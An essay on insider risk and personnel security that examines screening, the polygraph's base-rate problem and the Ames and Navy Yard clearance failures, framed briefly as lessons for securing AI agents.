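# Why it is hard to protect organisations from their own staff, and what this suggests about securing AI agents

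## What insider risk is and how organisations try to reduce it

Insider risk is the harm an organisation can expect from those it has trusted with access to things it values, such as its data, money, buildings, staff and reputation. Personnel security is the set of measures organisations use to manage the part of that risk that comes from people. Some measures are routine, such as checking a job applicant's work history. Others, such as requiring two managers to open a vault together, are used where one betrayal could be ruinous. Spies in intelligence agencies are the best-known insiders, but banks, software firms, hospitals and nuclear plants face the same problem, because they cannot operate without giving people access to things they could steal, break or disclose.

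Specialists disagree about who counts as an insider. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they extend "person" to "entity" so that the definition also covers AI agents. In their account, an organisation trusts people by giving them access, and an insider betrays that trust by exploiting the access, or intending to exploit it, in ways that could cause harm. They describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one expects that person's intentions or behaviour to be good. By this definition, an employer who removed every chance of harm would no longer be trusting anyone.

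Since May 2023, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises British organisations on physical and personnel security, has defined an insider much more broadly, as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources. It reserves "insider threat" for insiders who intend to cause harm or are likely to. The NPSA argues that people often cause harm without meaning to, so every organisation with staff has insider risk. In *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin, who once ran the NPSA's predecessor, accepts this logic but warns that careless use of the new wording could give staff the impression that none of them can be trusted. The narrower definition also has a practical advantage, because it separates the many people who have access from the few who misuse it, which is the distinction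 that detection has to make.

### Deliberate, careless and coerced insiders

Deliberate insiders know that what they are doing is illicit. Their acts range from fraud and the theft of trade secrets to sabotage, espionage and murder. Careless insiders break rules to save time or because they have not understood them. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how John Deutch, while director of the CIA, handled highly sensitive classified material on an insecure computer connected to the internet. The line between the two groups is blurred. The guide also describes the case of Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control computers of the Ignalina nuclear power plant to show that its security was poor, hoping for a reward.

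Coerced insiders may be entirely loyal. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The bank's vault opened only when two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced the men to help. Prosecutors later charged one of the two as a willing accomplice, but a court acquitted him. The bank could not have foreseen the coercion from a manager's past, because the pressure came suddenly and from outside.

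Insiders also differ in when they turn against their organisation. Some join with hostile intent, but Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became active only after they had joined. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a plant at Podolsk in Russia in 1992, had worked there for many years as a trusted employee. Outside influence plays a part in only some of these changes. In a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, Herbig (2017) examined 67 Americans who began spying or committing related offences after 1990. Sixty per cent had volunteered. Of those who were recruited, family or friends recruited 40 per cent and a foreign intelligence service recruited the rest.

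The true share of insiders who join with hostile intent could be higher than known cases suggest, because a professionally trained infiltrator may be better at staying hidden than an employee who turns against the organisation out of anger. Even so, many future insiders have nothing to hide when they apply, which limits what pre-employment screening can achieve.

### The ordinary defences

Employers start by screening applicants before granting them access. They confirm the applicant's identity, look for a criminal record, verify education and past jobs, and for sensitive posts ask about debts or ties to hostile groups. Some also use psychological assessments. Martin and Mercer cite evidence that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour, but the link is too weak to settle any single case. Official records are also limited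 evidence. Martin stresses in his RUSI commentary that a clean record shows only that nothing bad had been recorded by the date of the check. British rules let an ordinary security clearance run for ten years before a formal review.

Once staff have access, organisations try to reduce the risk through monitoring and support. Software can flag a user who sends sensitive files outside the organisation or whose activity suddenly changes, and confidential channels let colleagues raise concerns. Martin thinks automated tools are fairly good at catching clear breaches of rules, but they detect little of what staff do away from their screens. Support matters because employers could often help with the problems that push people towards harm, such as debt or a grievance. CREST's *Ten Top Tips on Insider Risk*, a summary of Martin's textbook, recommends this welfare approach over punishment at the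 first sign of trouble, because most people will never become harmful insiders.

Least privilege means giving each person or system only the access its task needs. It limits the damage an insider can do without anyone having to identify the insider. In practice, access tends to grow because people keep their old permissions when they change jobs, which security staff call privilege creep. They also keep the knowledge they gained in those jobs. Martin and Mercer add that a determined insider can usually find a way around access controls.

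The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together before a sensitive action can happen. A malicious insider then needs an accomplice, which makes the crime harder to arrange, but such conspiracies do happen. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of insider crimes in which about 10 per cent of cases were conspiracies, yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Attackers can also coerce both people, as they did at the Northern Bank, which had a two-person rule.

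Deterrence aims to change what people intend to do. Employers advertise their controls so that would-be thieves expect to be caught and hostile applicants look elsewhere. This can do little about carelessness, and even less about a manager who is being coerced by kidnappers holding their family.

Whether the other measures work as designed depends on the organisation's culture. On a visit to a Russian nuclear institute in the mid-2000s, Bunn saw two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, in the corridor to a vault of weapons-grade material. Every Thursday, the building next door processed medical isotopes and released enough radiation to trigger the American detector, so the staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. This routine gave any employee planning a theft a predictable day on which detection was weaker.

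Culture also covers how an organisation treats its people. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insider computer sabotage in which 92 per cent of attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, dispute or demotion. They conclude that fair complaint procedures and action against bullying bosses are cheap security measures. That seems sensible, though the study looked only at saboteurs, so it does not show how many people are demoted and do no harm.

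Screening and monitoring can both make two kinds of error. A false positive flags a harmless person or action as a threat, and a false negative passes a real threat as harmless. Which error is more common depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of a population that has the trait being looked for, such as the share of staff who are spies. When that share is tiny, even a good test will flag mostly innocent people.

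False positives can also cause false negatives, because people stop responding to alarms. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four layers of fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, and set off several intrusion detectors. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking them had been broken for months, and the guards had apparently grown tired of looking. The protesters were outsiders, but a security office that receives too many alerts about employees has the same reason to stop reading them.

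### What an employer can and cannot see

A more general problem underlies these weaknesses. Economists call it hidden action, meaning conduct that an employer cannot fully observe and so cannot directly reward or punish. An employer sees results and some behaviour. Results are a poor guide to honesty, since an honest worker can have a bad year and a thief can do excellent work. Behaviour is ambiguous too. A database administrator who copies customer records for a backup may type the same command as one who intends to sell them.

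Martin and Mercer name four components of trustworthiness: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Months of ordinary work give an employer a fair idea of someone's competence and consistency, but much weaker evidence about their intentions, which cannot be observed directly. This evidence is especially weak when the person is trying to conceal their intentions, because a capable spy has good reason to be punctual and helpful.

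Employers can reduce the risk slightly by giving staff only the access their jobs require, a practice called least privilege. But the access a job requires is usually the same access that makes harm possible. A cashier must handle cash, and an engineer must be able to read the code to fix it. Closer supervision has a similar limit, because supervisors also need access and somebody has to trust them. Bunn and Sagan cite a finding that guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

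### Why the evidence is thin

Organisations have little evidence to help them choose among these defences. Martin and Mercer call the evidence about the origins of insider risk "flimsy". Martin, who has spent much of his career in the field, writes that some published lists of warning behaviours appear to be based on little more than guesswork.

The most successful insiders are missing from the data. CREST concludes that a count of known cases measures an organisation's ability to detect insiders and is a poor guide to its risk. An employer that finds none may have loyal staff or poor detection. Herbig's study covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. This is about as full a public record as exists for any kind of insider, but she assumes that there are other cases which the authorities have not made public or have never uncovered. The publicly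 known spies may differ from the others in exactly the ways that matter.

Organisations also keep quiet about the insiders they do find. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 3 per cent of cyber incidents become public, and that this sample is skewed by industry, revenue and type of incident. The estimate covers attacks of every kind. We have no comparable figure for insiders, but embarrassment over a trusted employee is unlikely to make firms more forthcoming. In nuclear safety, operators routinely share reports of accidents and near misses through international bodies, but Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable in nuclear security.

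Secrecy also hampers technical research. *Chimera* (2025), a project that simulates insiders with language models, attributes the shortage of real data partly to privacy, since records of insiders' activity contain a lot of sensitive information about the organisation. Researchers who build detection software have therefore relied on the CERT dataset, a synthetic collection of emails, logons and file records. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a proposed replacement, reports that the CERT dataset has little variety of behaviour and no examples of insiders manipulating colleagues or moving data out in stages. A program that scores well on such data has only been shown to detect simulated insiders.

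Many of the cost figures come from companies with something to sell. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) gives an average of $19.5 million a year per organisation. All 354 organisations in the sample had suffered at least one material insider incident, so the average can't be applied to a typical firm. About $4.5 million of it comes from outsiders using stolen passwords, whom few people would call insiders, $10.3 million from negligence and $4.7 million from malicious staff. DTEX, a security vendor, sponsored the survey, and DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* credits "behavioral intelligence" tools with savings of $5.1 million. The survey is weak evidence of what insiders cost the economy or what monitoring saves, but it is still useful as a sign that carelessness causes more incidents than malice, 53 per cent against 27.

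### "Not in my organisation"

Missing evidence makes it easy for managers to believe that they have no problem, and Bunn and Sagan argue that many are already inclined to believe it. Their guide presents ten lessons from failures and grew out of a 2011 workshop at Stanford University, which compared insider cases across nuclear facilities, intelligence agencies, banks, casinos, drug manufacturers and bodyguard units. Because Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which something had gone wrong, their guide is much more useful for learning how defences fail than for estimating how often they do.

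The first of Bunn and Sagan's ten lessons is about an assumption they call NIMO, short for "not in my organization". Diamond mines and casinos plan on the basis that some employees will steal, but organisations that regard their staff as a carefully screened elite do not. Praising loyalty raises morale and helps people work together, but managers who do it often enough may start to assume that their staff are not a security risk. Background checks strengthen this belief, because everyone inside has passed one. Bunn and Sagan also describe the halo effect, a bias that leads individuals to assume they can trust colleagues they like.

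Their main example is the assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. In June 1984 she sent the army against Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple at Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine. Death threats followed, and the authorities posted extra security staff at her residence. The officer in charge of her protection later said that the reorganisation was meant to stop an attack from outside, and that nobody had foreseen one from within the house. Other officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, saying that she could not claim to be secular while removing people of one community from her home. On 31 October two of her Sikh guards shot her dead. One of them, Beant Singh, had served her for years and was her favourite. The other, Satwant Singh, had recently joined the unit.

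Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for purely personal or political reasons, and deferring to the officials here would have kept both of Gandhi's killers at the perimeter. But Gandhi had reasons to object beyond misplaced affection. The proposal did not single out either killer, and it would have put every Sikh guard under suspicion because of his religion when her government badly needed to show that it was not hostile to Sikhs in general.

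## The polygraph: testing many people to find a few spies

The polygraph, or lie detector, is the best-known attempt to find out what a person intends or is hiding, which background checks miss. American intelligence agencies use it to screen applicants and to retest staff every few years. The main difficulty is arithmetical, because very few of the people tested are spies, and it would remain even if the machine were much better. Critics usually attack the machine itself, with some reason.

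### What the machine records

A polygraph charts changes in breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while someone answers a series of yes-or-no questions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* explains. None of these measurements detects a lie, so the examiner compares the person's reactions to questions about security with their reactions to a set of comparison questions, and treats stronger reactions to the security questions as a sign of deception. The full examination also includes the interrogation around the test, in which the examiner can press for explanations and admissions.

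Inferring a lie from a bodily reaction is the weak step in a polygraph test. Fear of exposure affects the pulse, but so does an honest person's fear of not being believed. A committee of scientists wrote the standard scientific review, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), for the Department of Energy, which owns America's nuclear weapons laboratories. The committee cited evidence that truthful people may react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group, or if others already believe they are guilty. It expected only modest gains from better technique, because the bodily responses themselves are ambiguous.

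The questions asked in screening are also ambiguous. An investigator who knows that a file went missing can ask "Did you take the file home yesterday?", and both people know what would count as a truthful answer. Routine screening isn't prompted by a specific incident, so the examiner has to ask something like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An engineer who once grumbled to her husband about a delayed project may not know whether the honest answer is yes. The committee found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging answers to such questions. Testing applicants is harder still, because the examiner must guess at future conduct from past conduct of a different kind, such as whether someone who lied about taking drugs is likely to spy.

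### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The committee imagined an employer that polygraphs 10,000 people, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it believed real screening could achieve. An index of 0.90 means that if we picked one liar and one truthful person at random, the liar would show stronger signs of deception nine times out of ten. A test no better than tossing a coin would score 0.5.

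This is different from getting 90 per cent of the results right. The number of right results depends on the threshold, which is how strong a reaction has to be for the examiner to fail someone. The committee worked out the results for two thresholds.

| | Strict threshold, set to catch most spies | Lenient threshold, set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
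| Loyal staff who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal staff who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

Under the strict threshold, the employer catches eight of the ten spies but also fails 1,598 loyal people, about 200 for each spy caught. Nothing in the charts distinguishes those eight spies from the loyal people who failed. Under the lenient threshold, only 39 loyal people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The lenient threshold classifies more than 99.5 per cent of the 10,000 people correctly, but an employer who passed everybody without a test would classify about 99.9 per cent correctly.

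We can derive a general formula from the same reasoning. Suppose an organisation tests N people, and the base rate of threats among them is p. The test flags a share s of the threats and a share f of the harmless people. It therefore flags N × p × s threats and N × (1 − p) × f harmless people. The chance that a flagged person is a threat is the number of flagged threats divided by the number of people flagged, and N cancels out:

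**chance that a flagged person is a threat = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)**

This is Bayes' theorem, and it applies to any imperfect test for a rare trait, including tests of AI models. Failing the test multiplies the odds that someone is a threat by s/f. Under the strict threshold, s is 0.80 and f is 0.16, so a failed test makes the odds five times higher. That is real evidence, but the odds began at 1 to 999, so they rise to only about 1 to 200.

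Keeping the same test and the same strict threshold, and changing only the base rate, gives these results:

| Threats among those tested | Chance that someone who fails is a threat | Harmless people failed per threat caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 2,000 |

The top row resembles a criminal inquiry in which detectives already have good grounds to suspect everyone they test. A detective who has seen the polygraph work in such inquiries may sincerely recommend it for screening, where a failed test means almost nothing by itself. The National Research Council committee warned against inferring from success in the first setting that the test will work in the second. It also calculated that the base rate affects the number of false positives per spy far more than the test's threshold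 or accuracy does. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a test that catches eight of the ten spies could fail no more than about eight of the 9,990 loyal people if a failed result is to be more likely right than wrong.

Nobody knows the true base rate of spies in any agency. The committee pointed out that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history (Robert Hanssen, whom the bureau never polygraphed). The committee thought the rate of major threats in the security agencies was almost certainly far below 1 per cent. Many more people tell a spouse something classified than sell secrets to a foreign government, so a test for any unauthorised disclosure has a better ratio of hits to false alarms than a test for spying. But most of those hits will be people who made minor disclosures at home.

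### How good the evidence is

The assumed accuracy of 0.90 was generous. The committee based its estimates on 57 studies, all of which tested people about a specific incident, usually a mock crime staged by researchers. Only four also included the sort of general questions used in screening. Laboratory volunteers also have little at stake compared with employees, who may lose their careers if they fail a real test.

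Studies of real investigations have a different flaw: researchers often cannot establish independently who was lying. Some studies included cases in which the examiner already knew the evidence or the polygraph had influenced the outcome. If a suspect confesses because of a failed test, the confession seems to confirm the result, but a liar who passes and never confesses may not be counted as an error. The committee concluded that these weaknesses almost certainly inflate the estimates of accuracy. It still found that polygraph tests about specific incidents separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people not trained to beat them. It found only one field study of the accuracy of pre-employment screening, and that study was flawed.

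The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, takes a more favourable view. According to the Congressional Research Service, it cites 80 research projects since 1980 that put accuracy between 80 and 98 per cent. It concedes that most of them dealt with specific events, but argues that the same physiology is at work in screening and that no laboratory can reproduce real conditions. Suppose the top figure is right, and means that the test catches 98 per cent of spies and wrongly fails only 2 per cent of loyal staff. The test would then catch nearly all of the 10 spies, but it would also fail about 200 loyal employees, so about 95 per cent of those who failed would be innocent. Even if the association is right about accuracy, failing a screening test is not good evidence of spying.

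A former CIA officer notes in Defense One (2025) that assessments published in 2019 were as sceptical of the polygraph as the earlier ones. He overstates the 2003 review's findings when he says it concluded that the polygraph rests more on theatre than fact, because the committee did find a real signal in tests about specific incidents.

All of these figures assume that the spies do nothing to disguise their reactions. People can alter every response that a polygraph measures by physical or mental effort, and in some laboratory studies such countermeasures have made liars appear truthful. The National Research Council committee could not establish whether they would also fool an examiner trained to look for them. It worried that foreign intelligence services, which have the money and the motive, would coach their agents to use them, so the test may work worst on the people who are most important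 to catch.

Doctors also use imperfect tests to screen for uncommon conditions, but the committee observed that they either have a much more accurate test than the polygraph or can follow a positive result with a better test, usually one that is more invasive or expensive. In the odds form of the formula, a second test as good as the strict polygraph, with errors unrelated to the first, would multiply the odds by five again, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40, and a much better test would raise them further. Repeating the polygraph does not have this effect, because an honest person who reacts nervously to a question once will probably do so again. The committee saw good theoretical reasons to combine polygraphs with other kinds of evidence, but found that nobody had seriously studied how to do it.

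Without a follow-up test, security officers have to investigate the people a polygraph flags, which is slow. In 1988, while looking for the source of disastrous leaks about its Soviet operations, the CIA began investigating an employee who had repeatedly struggled with routine polygraphs. The actual spy, Aldrich Ames, had passed his in 1986. A colleague had also reported that the employee was spending more than a CIA salary would allow, but the money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), the inquiry took a year and diverted the only investigator assigned to the leaks. The agency also took the employee off sensitive operations.

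### How Aldrich Ames passed twice

Aldrich Ames worked on Soviet operations at the CIA, and in April 1985 he began selling details of those operations to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Ten people who had secretly helped the CIA and FBI were executed as a result. The Soviets paid him roughly $2.5 million. The CIA polygraphed him twice before the FBI arrested him in February 1994.

On 2 May 1986, shortly before he left for a post in Rome, Ames took his first polygraph in ten years. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever tried to recruit him. Ames explained that he worked against the Soviets, that a recent defector might have told them about him, and that he was worried they would approach him in Rome. The examiner accepted this, went through the questions again and passed him. When the FBI studied the charts in June 1993, it concluded that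 the examiner had never resolved the reaction, and it also saw signs of deception in Ames's answers about disclosing classified material. By then the FBI had good reason to think that Ames was a spy, which may have influenced how it read the charts.

The CIA got better evidence in November 1989, when a colleague of Ames told its counterintelligence staff that he was living beyond his means. He earned less than $70,000 a year and had just paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Ames let people believe that his Colombian wife came from a rich family, but the colleague was close enough to the couple to know that she did not. The investigator who followed up the tip soon found three large cash transactions. He then left for a two-month training course, nobody took over the case while he was away, and when he came back his managers gave him other leads. In late 1990 the investigators decided to wait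 for Ames's next scheduled polygraph so that he would not suspect anything.

That test took place on 12 April 1991, the same day the security office received a background investigation in which colleagues described spending that Ames's salary could not explain. One said they would not be surprised if Ames were a spy, then took the remark back. Nobody gave this material to the examiner, who asked only the standard question about money, which was whether Ames was concealing any financial difficulties. Ames said no and showed no reaction. He may well have been telling the truth, since the KGB had paid him about $1.8 million by 1989. The question was meant to find employees in debt and was poorly suited to finding one with unexplained wealth.

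Ames also showed no reaction when he denied working for a foreign intelligence service. But he reacted to a question about hidden contacts with foreigners, so the examiner stopped and recorded the test as incomplete. Four days later a different examiner tested him and passed him. The first examiner had doubts because of the money and left a note in the file: "I don't think he is a spy, but I am not 100% convinced".

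The pass reassured the investigators more than it should have, even if the polygraph was as accurate as the committee assumed. In the committee's hypothetical workforce, a spy passes the lenient test 80 per cent of the time and a loyal employee almost always passes, so a pass should lower the odds that someone is a spy by only about a fifth. Ames's purchase of a $540,000 house with cash on a civil servant's salary should have counted for much more. Instead, the pass and an inaccurate report from Bogotá about the wealth of his wife's family led the CIA to put its inquiry into Ames on hold that autumn. In August 1992, a joint CIA and FBI team matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official in 1985 and 1986. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that investigators could have had this information since 1986.

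The two official inquiries drew different conclusions about the polygraph. The CIA Inspector General called Ames's 1986 examination deficient and blamed the 1991 failure mainly on poor coordination. Both 1991 examiners said they might have tested Ames quite differently if they had known about his finances. The CIA was behind with its retests, and many examiners felt that managers cared more about the number of tests than their quality. The Inspector General was reluctant to conclude that the technique itself was inadequate.

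The senators were more critical and asked the CIA for a fundamental re-evaluation of the polygraph. Ames said that he had used no drugs or special method, and had simply followed the KGB's advice to relax and tried to be friendly and calm. If this was true, the senators reasoned, briefing examiners better would solve only part of the problem. Their view is more persuasive. An examiner who knew about the house would probably have asked sharper questions, but that information came from a colleague and public records, and investigators could have used it to look into Ames's bank records without giving him a polygraph.

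### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of the polygraph can accept most of this and still argue that it deters misconduct, discourages bad applicants and prompts admissions that an ordinary interview would not. An admission is useful even if the test is inaccurate, because investigators can check it without relying on the chart. In 2012 James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, expanded polygraph testing after a series of leaks. POGO's *Intelligence Chief Uses Unreliable Lie Detector Technology to Plug Media Leaks* reports that his office hoped to deter leakers as well as detect them.

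The National Research Council committee agreed that the polygraph probably has some value of this kind, but pointed out that the value comes from people's belief that the test works, whether or not it does. An agency that relies on this effect benefits when its staff overrate the polygraph, but its managers may come to overrate it too and relax other precautions. The effect is also likely to be weakest on a professional spy whose handlers have told him he has nothing to fear.

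Ames's own account supports both sides. He later said that he might not have started spying in April 1985 if he had known that he would face a polygraph the following year. His previous test was almost a decade old, and he had not expected another soon. This is unusually direct evidence of deterrence, although it comes from a convicted spy explaining himself after the fact. He also said that passing in 1986 had made him more confident and less anxious.

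Any deterrent effect has to be weighed against the harm of frightening honest people. Some good candidates will not apply to an agency where a polygraph test may mark them as disloyal, and some good employees will leave. In a 1999 study listed among the Federation of American Scientists' polygraph documents, a panel of senior scientists and engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, predicted that polygraph testing would probably make the country less secure. The panel members had an interest in avoiding the test, but they also belonged to the workforce whose departure would have done the damage.

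### From the 2006 rule to the leak tests of 2026

The Energy Department began polygraph screening in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from its laboratories. It initially tested about 800 people, but Congress repeatedly widened the programme, and by one estimate the rules eventually covered more than 20,000. After the committee published its findings, the department at first proposed to carry on as before, citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. Most public comments on the proposal were critical.

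The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) ended general screening without specific cause. Staff in the most sensitive posts still undergo a security evaluation every five years, but most of it is a review of their files. The rule allowed for a polygraph in five situations:

- the evaluation turns up signs of undisclosed foreign ties
- another agency requires a test before an employee joins its work within the department
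- another agency asks for a test before an employee moves there
- the department selects the employee at random
- the department is investigating a specific incident

The rule also forbids managers from punishing anyone or denying them access to secrets solely because of a test result. The Congressional Research Service reports that the number of people subject to testing fell to between 2,000 and 2,500. The rule was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, in August 2026.

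Most of this follows from the formula. If officials test someone because of an unexplained foreign contact, the odds of a real problem are higher than average, so a failed test is stronger evidence. Random testing lacks this advantage because a randomly chosen employee is no more likely than any other to be a spy. The Department of Energy defended random testing purely as a deterrent, citing the committee's remark that unpredictable tests probably deter better than scheduled ones.

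Other departments have since used the polygraph to look for people who talk to journalists, and the Washington Examiner's *What are polygraphs and why is the Trump administration using them* (2025) describes cabinet officials doing this. The largest known case followed press reports in 2026 that the war with Iran was depleting American stocks of missiles and interceptors. According to Swan, Entous and Haberman, in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*, investigators tested roughly 50 officers and civilians on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers. They asked whether these people had given classified information to the press, and specifically about the munitions. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reports that several dozen people were tested, including officials from US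 Central Command. Two of its sources said that nobody had failed the questions about leaking.

This was a better use of the polygraph than routine screening, because the questions concerned a known event and the base rate may have been fairly high, since one CBS source said that very few people had access to the information. Even so, the result cannot clear the people who took the test. If exactly one of the 50 was a leaker, then at the error rates in the committee's table for the strict threshold, about eight of the 49 innocent people should have failed, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 5,000. If CBS's sources are right, either this test was far more accurate than the committee thought possible, or the examiners used a lenient standard, perhaps by accepting people's explanations, as Ames's examiner did in 1986.

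Under a lenient standard, the leaker would pass four times out of five. If an investigator initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that one of the 50 was the leaker, learning that nobody had failed should lower that estimate only to about 45 per cent. The leaker may also have been outside the group. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not take the test, and Khaama Press' *Pentagon Gives Polygraph Tests to About 50 Staffers* puts the whole Joint Staff at between 1,500 and 2,000 people.

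The publicity may also have weakened the tests as a deterrent. The National Research Council committee had warned that a polygraph programme would deter much less if many people knew that nobody failed. Anyone at the Pentagon thinking of calling a reporter can now read that several dozen colleagues were tested and all passed the questions about leaks.

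## US security clearances: vetting that has to be repeated and paid for

The US government polygraphs only some of the people it trusts with secrets, but nearly all of them need a security clearance. This is an official decision that someone may see classified information up to a set level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret). The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes 85 per cent of these decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). A clearance is based on a person's past, so it starts to go out of date as soon as an official grants it. The government therefore has to keep checking the same people and pay for each check.

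### How the government grants a clearance

An applicant first fills in a long questionnaire. Investigators then check the answers, as a former intelligence official describes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. They may look at the applicant's jobs, finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and criminal record, and interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives. For a Secret clearance in the 2000s, they mostly searched records, and interviewed the applicant only if they found something adverse.

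An official called an adjudicator then compares the file with written guidelines. In 2013 these covered 13 subjects, including crime, debt, alcohol and mental health. A problem in one of these areas did not automatically disqualify anyone, because the adjudicator could decide that an old debt or arrest no longer mattered. A favourable decision makes a person eligible for access, which the employer then grants if the job requires it.

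Until recently, investigators repeated the process every five years for Top Secret clearances, every ten for Secret and every fifteen for Confidential, as the House Oversight Committee's *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014) explains. Between investigations, clearance holders had to report their own problems, and colleagues and supervisors had to report one another's. Officials called this continuous evaluation but had no effective way to enforce the reporting.

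### What investigators missed about Aaron Alexis

On 16 September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a computer technician with a Secret clearance, shot dead 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard and wounded four more before police killed him. He had entered with a valid pass. The U.S. Navy's *Report of the Investigation into the Fatal Shooting Incident* (2013) traces how he got and kept his clearance.

Alexis applied for a clearance in 2007, when he joined the Navy. On the questionnaire he falsely denied having any arrests, overdue debts or traffic fines above $150. FBI records showed that Seattle police had arrested him in 2004 for malicious mischief, so an investigator interviewed him. Alexis said that he had deflated a man's tyres in retaliation and that prosecutors had dropped the charge. In fact he had shot out a construction worker's tyres because he thought the man had disrespected him, and he had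 told the police that he blacked out from anger.

The clearance investigators never learned about the gun. The House Oversight Committee partly blames local police, because Seattle's was one of 450 departments that failed to cooperate fully with background investigators. But the investigators also closed the case without finding out how Alexis had supported himself during four years without a job.

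In March 2008 the Navy's adjudicators ordered a new credit report on Alexis, which showed further debts he had not disclosed. They cleared him five days later. The Navy's inquiry concluded that they should have sent the file back for more work, and could find no record of their reasoning. Most people who later looked him up in the clearance database could see only his clearance level and its date, so they could not tell that anyone had had doubts about him.

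The inquiry concluded only that a better investigation may have ended his access in 2008. Prosecutors had dropped the only charge against him, and very few young men with debts and a bad temper go on to kill anyone. The evidence that he was dangerous became much stronger later.

### The warnings that never reached the adjudicators

Police arrested Alexis in Georgia in August 2008 after he damaged furniture in a nightclub, and in Texas in September 2010 for firing a gun inside city limits. Neither case led to a conviction. His squadron should have reported both arrests to the adjudicators but did not report either. According to the U.S. Navy, his commanders were considering whether he was fit for the service, and had become complacent about his clearance because his daily work did not involve secrets. He left in January 2011 with an honourable discharge.

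The Experts, an IT subcontractor, hired him in September 2012. He had been out of the Navy for less than two years, so his clearance was still valid. The company paid for a search for criminal convictions, which correctly found none. His next clearance investigation was not due until 2017.

In August 2013 the company sent Alexis to a naval base in Newport, Rhode Island. Over several days he told colleagues and police that three people were following him from hotel to hotel, talking to him through the walls and using a microwave machine to keep him awake. Naval police found that he had taken his bed apart and taped a microphone to the ceiling. They decided he was not an immediate danger, which was the test in state law. Nobody had trained them to consider his clearance as well. The city police faxed their own report to the base in case he got worse.

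Managers at The Experts were worried enough about Aaron Alexis to take him off the job, and on 7 August the company's security officer withdrew his access. Two days later his mother told the managers that he had been paranoid before. They nevertheless decided that their information was rumour and that reporting it might violate his privacy. The security officer restored his access that afternoon, and nobody told the government. The company then sent him to four more sites, one of them in Newport, before assigning him to the Navy Yard. He bought a shotgun two days before the attack.

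The inquiry concluded that Alexis would have lost his access if the company had reported him and officials had acted properly on the report. This seems right, because the managers knew far more in August 2013 than any investigator could have found in 2007. Privacy may have been their real concern, but they also stood to lose a technician they needed for a contract. Reports were rare throughout that contract. HP Enterprise Services, the main contractor, had never given the Navy's security officials for the contract adverse information about anyone, and knew of no case in which The Experts had reported an employee. The Navy offices in charge produced no evidence that they had checked.

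### The company that skipped its own reviews

The government had contracted out the investigation of Alexis. US Investigations Services (USIS), the largest outside supplier of background checks, signed off on it, according to Vermont Public's *DOJ Alleges Fraudulent Security Checks By Firm That Vetted Snowden* (2014). USIS had also vetted Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets from the National Security Agency in 2013.

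In January 2014 the Justice Department filed a fraud complaint against USIS. According to POGO's *DOJ Sues Firm That Screened Edward Snowden and Navy Yard Shooter* (2014), the complaint alleged that between March 2008 and September 2012 the company sent the government at least 665,000 investigations, about 40 per cent of its cases, without properly reviewing them. Staff called this "dumping" or "flushing", and The Hill's *Background check company that screened Snowden to forfeit $30M* quotes a 2010 message in which an employee wrote "Flushed everything like a dead goldfish". Blake Percival, a former USIS director of fieldwork, had exposed the practice in a 2011 lawsuit.

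The government alleged that USIS had marked 665,000 investigations as complete without the final quality review its contract required, not that it had invented them. The alleged scheme cannot explain the failures in Alexis's case, because investigators closed his file in August 2007, seven months before the scheme is supposed to have begun.

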